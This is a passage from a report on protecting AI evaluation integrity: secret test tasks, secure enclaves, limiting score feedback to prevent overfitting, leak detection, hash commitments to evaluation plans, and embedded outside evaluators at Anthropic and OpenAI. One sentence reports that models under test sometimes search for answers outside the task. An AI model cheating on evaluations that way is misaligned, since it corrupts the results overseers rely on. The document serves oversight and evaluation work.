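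One objection to secrecy is that a developer knows its model best and could help the evaluator if it knew more about the test. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the organisation now called METR. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead tell the evaluator more about the model, and that the extra independence may be worth some duplicated work. Their reply is convincing for the invented plan, because the developer already knows the design and can use practice tasks to advise on tools and settings.

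### Contracts

A contract is the weakest protection. It can forbid the developer from logging the questions, keeping them after a certain date, or training on them. Some developers already offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store the data those customers send. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers apply this to outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify it. Sculley and colleagues add that the company must not change its policy later, and that everyone who handles the data must follow it without error.

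Google DeepMind staff are more positive about the record so far. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outsiders' test questions confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that the same measures might not prevent an accidental leak, but they give no example of a private test that leaked this way. Contracts may therefore work most of the time, but the institute cannot tell whether one has been broken until a score looks wrong.

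The contract should at least require the developer to report any accidental storage of the tasks, so that the institute knows when to replace them. It should also cover any cloud company that runs the model for the developer.

An evaluator can also limit how much of its test material it exposes. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, have a "semi-private" set for models on company servers and a separate set that they never send to those servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set.

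### The evaluator's own machines

If the institute has a copy of the weights and runs the model on computers with no outside connection, the developer never receives the test questions. This protects the tasks better than any other method, and it is easy when the weights are public, as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 showed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models under test sometimes look for answers outside the task, so the institute still has to secure the computers against the model.

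Developers of closed models rarely agree to give evaluators their weights, because the weights are valuable and each additional copy could be stolen. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

A neutral host could run the tests as a compromise. For some contests, Kaggle runs entrants' programs offline, much as NIST runs face recognition software. Bucknall and colleagues likewise suggest an intermediary that both sides trust. But the host would hold both the weights and the tasks, and the developer would have to give up some control over its model.

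### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave lets the model and the test run together on hardware that hides each from the other's owner. It protects the tasks less completely than an institute's own disconnected computer, but it also protects the model's weights, so developers are more likely to accept it.

The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that even the owner of the computer cannot read. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software that is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint, so before sending anything, the developer and the institute each check that it matches the fingerprint of the software they agreed on.

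This only helps if the agreed software doesn't leak the tasks, so both sides need to inspect it. But the developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide parts of the code if the enclave can confirm that those parts use only functions from an approved list of mathematical operations, none of which can send data out.

### The trial with stand-ins

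In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this out with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

1. The institute and Anthropic each set up a server holding its own material, along with a made-up version in the same format. OpenMined's software, PySyft, ran on both servers and in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.
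2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the made-up versions, and submitted it with rules on how it could use the real material and who would receive the results.
3. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules, could check the enclave's fingerprint, and signed their approval.
4. The model and the questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the test ran.
5. The researcher received the results, and the enclave deleted what remained and shut down.

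The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took under two hours.

Neither side risked a real secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and the test used five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code, though not the questions. The trial therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it this way, but not whether either would trust the method with something valuable. Its short running time is also a poor basis for estimating how long it would take to test a frontier model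 on 200 long tasks.

### The trials with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced larger trials on August 27, 2026. The nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model with secret weights. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used questions meant to draw out content that would be harmful in that country.

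The model ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. OpenMined says the 2024 trial did not achieve this.

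Trask and colleagues disclose gaps in the protection. AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against an approved list, because removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check that it matched its published source.

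These gaps matter because Google was both the model's owner and the cloud provider. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. Here, AVERI also had to trust Google's hidden code and verification. An accidental leak is still much less likely than in ordinary testing, because the questions never reach Google's normal logs. The arrangement gives less assurance that a developer determined to read the questions could not do so.

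The technical report gives neither scores nor the number of questions the evaluators used. The trials also do not show that the method works for the largest models, which need many connected chips. According to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between these chips could reveal information about a model. A hacking test would add another difficulty, because the simulated network would have to run inside the enclave or communicate with it securely.

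Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Both reports put the loss of computing performance below 5%, and Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review take more effort than the computing. An institute that wants to use an enclave in the last 20 business days before a release should therefore finish the agreements and most of the review in the three months before that period.

### How scores give a test away

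Even a perfect enclave would return a score, and a developer can learn about a hidden test from repeated scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) show how in *The Ladder*, using yes-or-no questions. A participant fills in many answer sheets at random, submits them all and keeps those that score above 50%. For the final sheet, the participant takes the majority answer to each question from the sheets it kept.

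With 200 questions, the kept sheets get about 52.8% of the answers right on average. The majority vote adds up these small advantages, so after 100 submissions the final sheet gets about 65% right, although the participant has learned nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions.

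In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used pure noise to show how reusing held-out data can inflate a score. They created 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so that no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They used half the records for training and held out the other half. Then they selected the numbers that seemed to predict the label in both halves. A predictor built from 500 of these numbers scored over 63% on the held-out records, although its true accuracy was 50%. Nobody can solve a hacking task by random guessing, but developers can make a similar mistake when they use a withheld test to choose between versions of a model. NIST limits submissions of face recognition software to prevent developers from gradually fitting their software to its tests.

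Evaluators sometimes give out enough scores for this to matter. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024, ARC-AGI's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

Real competitions have often shown less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Sculley and colleagues cite research that found rankings on Kaggle's public leaderboards closely matched rankings on data for which contestants had never received scores. But stable rankings provide little assurance about a release threshold, because the threshold depends on the score itself.

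### Limiting submissions and feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a participant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Participants therefore learn nothing from small lucky gains, and the possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. On a hacking test the developer wants a lower score, so a new score would be reported only if it were lower than the previous best by a clear margin. If a repaired model went from 55% to 53%, the institute would report no clear improvement.

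Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method that starts from the participant's score on its own data. If the hidden score is close to that score, the participant learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, it receives the hidden score with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. In the experiment with pure noise, the method prevented the false gain. Similarly, a developer could report its model's score on practice tasks, and the institute could say whether the hidden score was within 10 points.

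Neither method gives a useful guarantee for a test as small as the invented one. With 200 tasks and three submissions, the Ladder's worst-case bound still allows an error of more than 45 percentage points. Revealing less generally helps, and Dwork and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much. They count the histories of feedback that a developer could have received and multiply the chance of a misleading result by that number.

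For one model chosen in advance, a score on 200 random tasks has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more than 12 points from the true rate. The table gives the worst case for a third model that the developer designs after receiving two results.

| Feedback after each test | Possible replies | Histories after two tests | Upper limit on the chance of a misleading third score |
|---|---|---|---|
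| Pass or fail | 2 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10 points | 11 | 121 | 12% |
| Exact number of tasks solved | 201 | 40,401 | No guarantee |

The true risk is usually far below these limits, but the comparison is a good reason to give the developer only a pass or fail while it can still submit another version. Rounding scores to a whole percentage point hardly helps. Blum and Hardt show that their attack still works if the rounding is finer than 1/√*n*, or about 7 percentage points for 200 tasks. The institute can publish the exact scores of all attempts once the release decision is final.

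Separate scores for each type of attack would reveal more. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports simulated attacks on several benchmarks. On one, the 90th-percentile gap between leaderboard scores and scores on held-out data was 11.9 points when participants saw results by category and 3.5 points when they saw only new overall records. The simulations used up to 32,768 submissions, many more than an institute would accept. Telling a developer once, in words, what kind of attack its model was good at should therefore do little harm.

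Three tests per model would be a reasonable limit, with some new tasks each time. The institute should count submissions from a company and its affiliates together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that under the Ladder, the number of hidden questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. If a company could submit under four names, the test would need four times as many hidden questions.

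Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions also makes that version look better than it is, a problem that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the winner's curse. Before the final test, the developer should therefore name the version it intends to release, and the test should include tasks that were not used to choose it.

### Finding out whether a test has leaked

The easiest way to look for a leak is to put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, the file was almost certainly in its training data. An institute could also give each developer's copy a different string, to show which copy leaked.

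The institute can't rely on a marker to detect all copying, because someone may copy the questions without the string, and a model may have trained on a file without memorising the string. The institute also shouldn't include the marker in the text it sends to a model, because the model could learn to recognise the test by it.

Another method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new school mathematics problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest at the time showed little or no drop. This method works even if a model has seen only paraphrases of the old questions. However, the new problems have to be as difficult as the old ones, which is harder to achieve for hacking tasks than for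 school mathematics.

An institute can avoid some of this difficulty by writing all its tasks together and publishing a random selection. It can then look for a gap between scores on the public and private tasks, as Meta plans to do with GIM. Sculley and colleagues give another example, FACTS Grounding, which publishes half of its test.

Chance alone will produce some gap. If a model can solve 50% of the tasks in both parts, the gap will be smaller than

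1.96 × √(0.25/*a* + 0.25/*b*)

about 95% of the time, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of public and private tasks.

| Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap needed to rule out chance at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | About 44 points |
| 50 | 150 | About 16 points |
| 100 | 100 | About 14 points |
| 200 | 200 | About 10 points |

This check reliably finds only large leaks. Suppose a model has memorised some of 50 public tasks and can solve half of all other tasks. If it has memorised 16, its expected gap is 16 points, and the check will miss the leak about half the time. If it has memorised about 22, the check will catch the leak four times out of five. An institute that checks 20 clean models should also expect to flag one of them by mistake. A suspicious gap is therefore a reason to test again with new tasks before accusing anyone.

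Publishing 100 tasks just for this check would be a mistake, because it would give developers more to imitate and reduce the smallest detectable gap by only two points. The five unscored examples recommended earlier are far too few for the check, but the institute can use retired tasks instead. After one year, it would have 50 of them to compare with its secret tasks. If the newer tasks differ in difficulty, the institute can correct for this by measuring the same gap in an older model that finished training before the retired tasks were published.

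To detect whether private tasks have leaked, the institute needs tasks that it has never sent to any developer, like the reserve that AVERI used. Comparing scores on the public and private tasks would not reveal a leak if the developer had logged all 150 private tasks and trained on them along with the 50 public ones, because the model would do equally well on both. With 150 used tasks and 50 new ones, the gap in scores must again be about 16 points to be detectable. On a hacking test, the model could score either higher or lower on the used tasks, because the developer may have trained it to fail them.

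### Retiring and replacing tasks

The plan should list, before testing starts, the reasons for which the institute will retire a task. Clear reasons include a report that the developer stored the task, its appearance on the web, and its disclosure to the developer during a dispute. If a gap between scores on used and new tasks persists in a second test, the institute should retire the whole used set. The institute also needs harder tasks once most models can solve nearly all the current ones, even if nothing has leaked.

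How often an evaluator should replace tasks that show no sign of a leak depends on how it protects them. Suppose four developers each submit two models a year, and each new task takes 11 hours of expert work, as Meta's did.

| Rule | New tasks a year | Expert hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Use each task in only one evaluation | 1,600 | 17,600 |
| Never send the same developer a task twice | 400 | 4,400 |
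| Replace a quarter of the set each year | 50 | 550 |

Sculley and colleagues' strict rule would require using each task only once, which would keep about eight people busy all year. Sending the same 200 tasks to all four developers, then replacing them all for the next round of models, would need about two people. This second approach protects the test if a developer trains on the tasks it received, but not if the tasks spread from one company to another. Replacing all the tasks each round is a sensible minimum when contracts are the only protection. Replacing a quarter of them each year is reasonable if the tests run in an enclave or on the institute's own computers and developers receive little feedback.

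These figures leave out retests, studies of how well people do on the new tasks, and the cost of building simulated control systems. Some tests can use new material that appears naturally. Sculley and colleagues describe the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest whose organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems that people reported during those months. An institute could do the same with newly discovered security flaws, but it would have to wait for suitable flaws to appear, and a developer is unlikely to hold back a finished model for three months.

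Replacing tasks can also change what the threshold means. If the new tasks are harder, a model that scored 52% on the old set might score 47% on the new one and pass a test it should fail. Running both sets on an older model helps detect this, but with 200 tasks in each, a difference of up to about 10 points could be due to chance. It is safer to write a large pool at the start and draw each year's set from it at random, so that no set is systematically harder than another. A pool of 600 tasks would take about 6,600 hours of work, which the institute would have to pay for before the first test, and some tasks might be out of date before it used them.

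## Letting outsiders check a plan they have not seen

Outsiders cannot read the 200 hacking tasks while they are in use, so they cannot tell whether the institute changed some of them after learning the score. The institute can remove this doubt by publishing, on the day it agrees the plan, a short code that anyone can later compare with the tasks. Whether the testers followed the plan is harder to establish, and outsiders depend on people with access to find out. Since October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let evaluators work inside the company.

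### Publishing a code for a secret document

A code of this kind is called a cryptographic commitment. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

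For the invented plan, the steps would be:

1. The institute puts the final plan, including all 200 tasks, in one file and generates a random number 77 digits long.
2. It adds the number to the end of the file and computes the hash of the whole.
3. The institute and the developer both publish the hash and the date. The developer does not need to see the tasks to do this.
4. When the tasks are no longer in use, the institute releases the file and the number. Anyone can join them, compute the hash again and compare.

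The random number stops people from guessing what is in the file. Suppose the parties hashed only the terms of the plan, and an outsider knew every word of them except the threshold, a whole number from 10% to 90%. The outsider could hash all 81 possible versions and find the match in less than a second. Adding the random number gives each version 10⁷⁷ possible endings, far too many for any computer to try. The parties should also state the length of the random number in advance. Otherwise, if the terms ended in "50", someone could later claim that they ended in "5" and that the zero belonged to the random number.

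Readers need the whole file to check a single hash of it. An institute that wants to release tasks one at a time can use a hash tree instead. For a set of 200 tasks, it gives each task its own random number and hashes the two together. It then hashes the results in pairs, moving any odd one up unchanged, and repeats this until one hash is left, which takes eight rounds. It publishes only that last hash. To reveal task 37, it releases the task, its random number and the neighbouring hash at each level, at most eight hashes in all. A reader can then recompute the path to the published hash, while the other 199 tasks stay secret. The institute could just as well publish a list of all 200 hashes, which would fill a few pages, but a tree is more useful for thousands of tasks.

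Revealing individual tasks lets outsiders inspect a sample. In an earlier example, 33 of the 200 tasks rejected every correct solution. If the institute revealed 20 tasks at random after the test, the sample would include at least one of the 33 about 98% of the time. The institute shouldn't choose the 20 itself, because it could pick tasks it knows are sound. The parties can agree beforehand to select them using a lottery draw held after they publish the hash. Replacing the 20 revealed tasks would take about 220 hours of expert work, and a security-cleared reviewer would have to inspect any of the 20 that contain a working method of attack.

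No developer or testing institute seems to have published a cryptographic commitment to an evaluation plan for a frontier model. The method is decades old and costs almost nothing, so expense does not explain its absence. The trials with secure enclaves used a similar fingerprint, but it identified the software that ran the test.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A match between the plan's hash and the published hash proves that the text existed when the hash was published and that nobody has changed it since. The publication date is only as reliable as the site that hosts the hash, because a company can edit its own website. The parties should use a site that neither controls, such as a public research registry.

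An institute and a developer that wanted to cheat could also publish hashes of 81 plans in different places, one for each possible threshold, and later reveal only the plan that suited the result. A single public register would prevent this if it gave each model one numbered entry that both parties signed. Readers could then ignore any plan that was not in the register, and ask about any entry whose plan the parties never revealed.

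A commitment can be valid even if the plan is bad. For example, the threshold may be far too high, or the tasks may have little to do with attacks on power companies. Someone competent has to read the plan before the parties sign it, and then publish an opinion on it, as the power engineers would in the arrangement proposed earlier. The sample of 20 tasks provides a later check on the plan's quality.

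A match also doesn't show that the testers followed the plan. They may have tuned the model for three days when the plan required two weeks, or the developer may have released a different version from the one they tested. To make the version checkable, the developer can compute a hash of the model's weights on the day of the test, and an evaluator inside the company can later compare it with the hash of the model that customers use. To check the tuning and everything else the testers did, outsiders need a report of what departed from the plan and somebody who can confirm it.

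### Leaving a copy with a third party

Cryptography cannot make the parties open a commitment, so they can withhold the file if the result is embarrassing. To prevent this, they can leave the file and the random number with a third party, such as a university archive or another country's testing institute, with instructions to release them on a fixed date. The hash would then show that the third party had not altered its copy.

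Researchers in other fields can already do something like this through the Open Science Framework, a registry that lets them file a research plan and keep it private for up to four years. An institute could deposit the terms of an evaluation plan there today. The registry would be a poor place for the 200 tasks, because each extra copy could be stolen. The institute could instead encrypt the task file and divide the key among three organisations so that any two of them could open it together. A thief would then need to steal parts of the key from two organisations, and one uncooperative holder could not block the release.

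A holder that only stores the plan cannot say whether it is good, but it should at least be free to confirm that the plan exists, when it arrived and whether anyone has asked to replace it. In the FrontierMath case, Epoch held the secret material but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had paid for it. The EU code of practice partly resembles a deposit because the AI Office receives a developer's full framework and report. But the report describes finished tests, so it does not show what the developer had planned.

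### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers had little freedom to report on a company's conduct. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the contract terms as confidential. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

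In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. One measure under discussion was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work.

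Anthropic announced its arrangement first. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems in almost the same way as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

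OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each assessor's terms in detail. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms from OpenAI and Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

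| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What the evaluators see | Internal tools and systems, almost as the company's risk team does | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, old transcripts and safety-case documents |
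| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluators may say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether their findings depended on it | How redactions affect their conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected their conclusions |
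| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work.

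These terms are a clear improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 companies zero on whether they promised that outside evaluators could report without suppression. Apollo and Transluce can now explain publicly what they were unable to do. Under the 2025 contracts, even publishing the terms would have needed OpenAI's permission. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

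The evaluators' access at OpenAI also falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

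An outsider checking an evaluation plan may learn more from the developer's Slack and conversations with staff than from access to the model. If the developer quietly dropped a test or reinterpreted its threshold, the evidence would probably be in messages between employees. An evaluator who sees only the final test results may never learn about the dropped test.

None of these terms gives an evaluator the right to see a plan before testing starts. METR's access at Anthropic is probably wide enough for its staff to find such plans if they exist. Transluce will see evaluations and safety-case documents that OpenAI selects. For the invented plan, the developer should have to give the evaluator the terms on the day of the agreement. The evaluator should read the 200 tasks at the institute, because opening them on a computer supplied by the developer, like those Transluce will use, could reveal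 them to the developer.

### What redactions leave for the reader

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these rights work in practice. METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR used its right to say that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

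A reader therefore knows how large the gap is but has to trust METR's judgement about what it contains. This requires a lot of trust because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Access can still reveal a disagreement that outsiders would otherwise miss. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agree that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but think the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after July 15, so readers learned of the dispute too late to influence what the company did with those models.

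All three agreements let the company redact non-public or confidential information, which is another reason to publish the threshold and the consequences in advance. If the threshold is already public, the company cannot use its redaction rights to stop an evaluator from reporting that the threshold changed. The company and the evaluator can also agree beforehand on a few facts that the company may never redact, such as the final score, the number of attempts and the date of every change to the plan.

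### Reporting what changed

Testers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as a broken grading script or late access from the developer. Medical researchers, who have long registered trials in advance, compare the finished study with the registered plan and explain the differences. A report on the invented evaluation could list and explain its departures from the plan in the same way.

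| In the plan | What happened | Reason | When the testers decided | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score all 200 tasks | They discarded eight that the model had passed | The scripts accepted wrong solutions | After they knew the score | From 51% to 49% |
| Tune the model for two weeks | They tuned it for nine days | Access came late | Before scoring | Unknown, perhaps lower |
| Repeat the test with other hacking tools | They dropped the repeat | They ran out of time | Before scoring | None, but one result is weaker evidence than two |

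The decision in the first row deserves the most suspicion because the testers made it after seeing the score, and it moved the score below the threshold. The plan could require testers to report the score both ways and apply the stricter result unless an outside reviewer agrees that the eight tasks were faulty.

Dropped tests belong on the list even if they produced no results. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a test that went badly from one that never took place, which was the problem with the missing section on censorship in CAISI's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a similar gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to internal models for the report. METR sent them the draft to inform them, not to get their approval, but it had also offered participants the option to withdraw without public disclosure. Readers therefore cannot know whether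 another company joined and then withdrew.

Evaluators and developers have published partial records of this kind. When METR (2026) updated its review of an Anthropic risk report in May, it released both versions with an appendix on the differences. OpenAI had outsiders review its method for estimating the worst misuse of its open model gpt-oss, and changed the method in response. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is close to a record of how a plan changed before the final test, although OpenAI compiled the record itself.

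To judge whether a report is complete, readers can use STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, but most of it would suit a hacking test. It asks developers to report on six subjects:

- which threat the test relates to, with an example question and the score that would cause concern
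- how the testers built and graded the test
- which version of the model they tested, and how they drew out its abilities
- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is
- how people did on the same test
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

STREAM applies to the report, so a developer could complete every item without having planned anything in advance. The parties can fix this by filling in the template twice. Before testing, they would complete everything except the results and publish a hash of that version. They would then release that version with the finished report, so readers could easily spot any difference between the two that is missing from the list of departures. STREAM also barely covers the evaluators' working conditions, which Transluce plans to document with AEF-1, a separate standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

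### What outsiders still have to trust

Each method replaces some trust in the developer and the institute, but asks for trust in something else.

| Method | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The plan has not changed since the hash appeared | The plan was sensible, the testers followed it, and the parties will open it |
| Hash tree with a random sample | The sampled tasks belong to the original set and work | The institute used the same tasks in the test |
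| Deposit with a third party | Who holds the plan and when it will come out | The holder will keep it safe and release it on time |
| Evaluator inside the company | The evaluator's conclusions, and what the company restricted | The evaluator's competence and independence, and the redacted evidence |
| List of departures | Whether the reported changes affected the outcome | The list is complete |
| STREAM report | Whether the developer left out a subject | The entries are true |

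A hash takes the least effort of these methods and gives the firmest proof, but it proves only a small point. An evaluator inside the company can check much more, but readers have to rely on that person's word. The two methods work well together. The developer could let the evaluator read the terms behind the published hash before testing starts and observe what follows. The evaluator would then publish one sentence saying whether the testing and the release decision matched those terms and, if not, where they differed. That sentence would contain no hacking tasks or trade secrets, so the developer would have trouble justifying a request to redact it.
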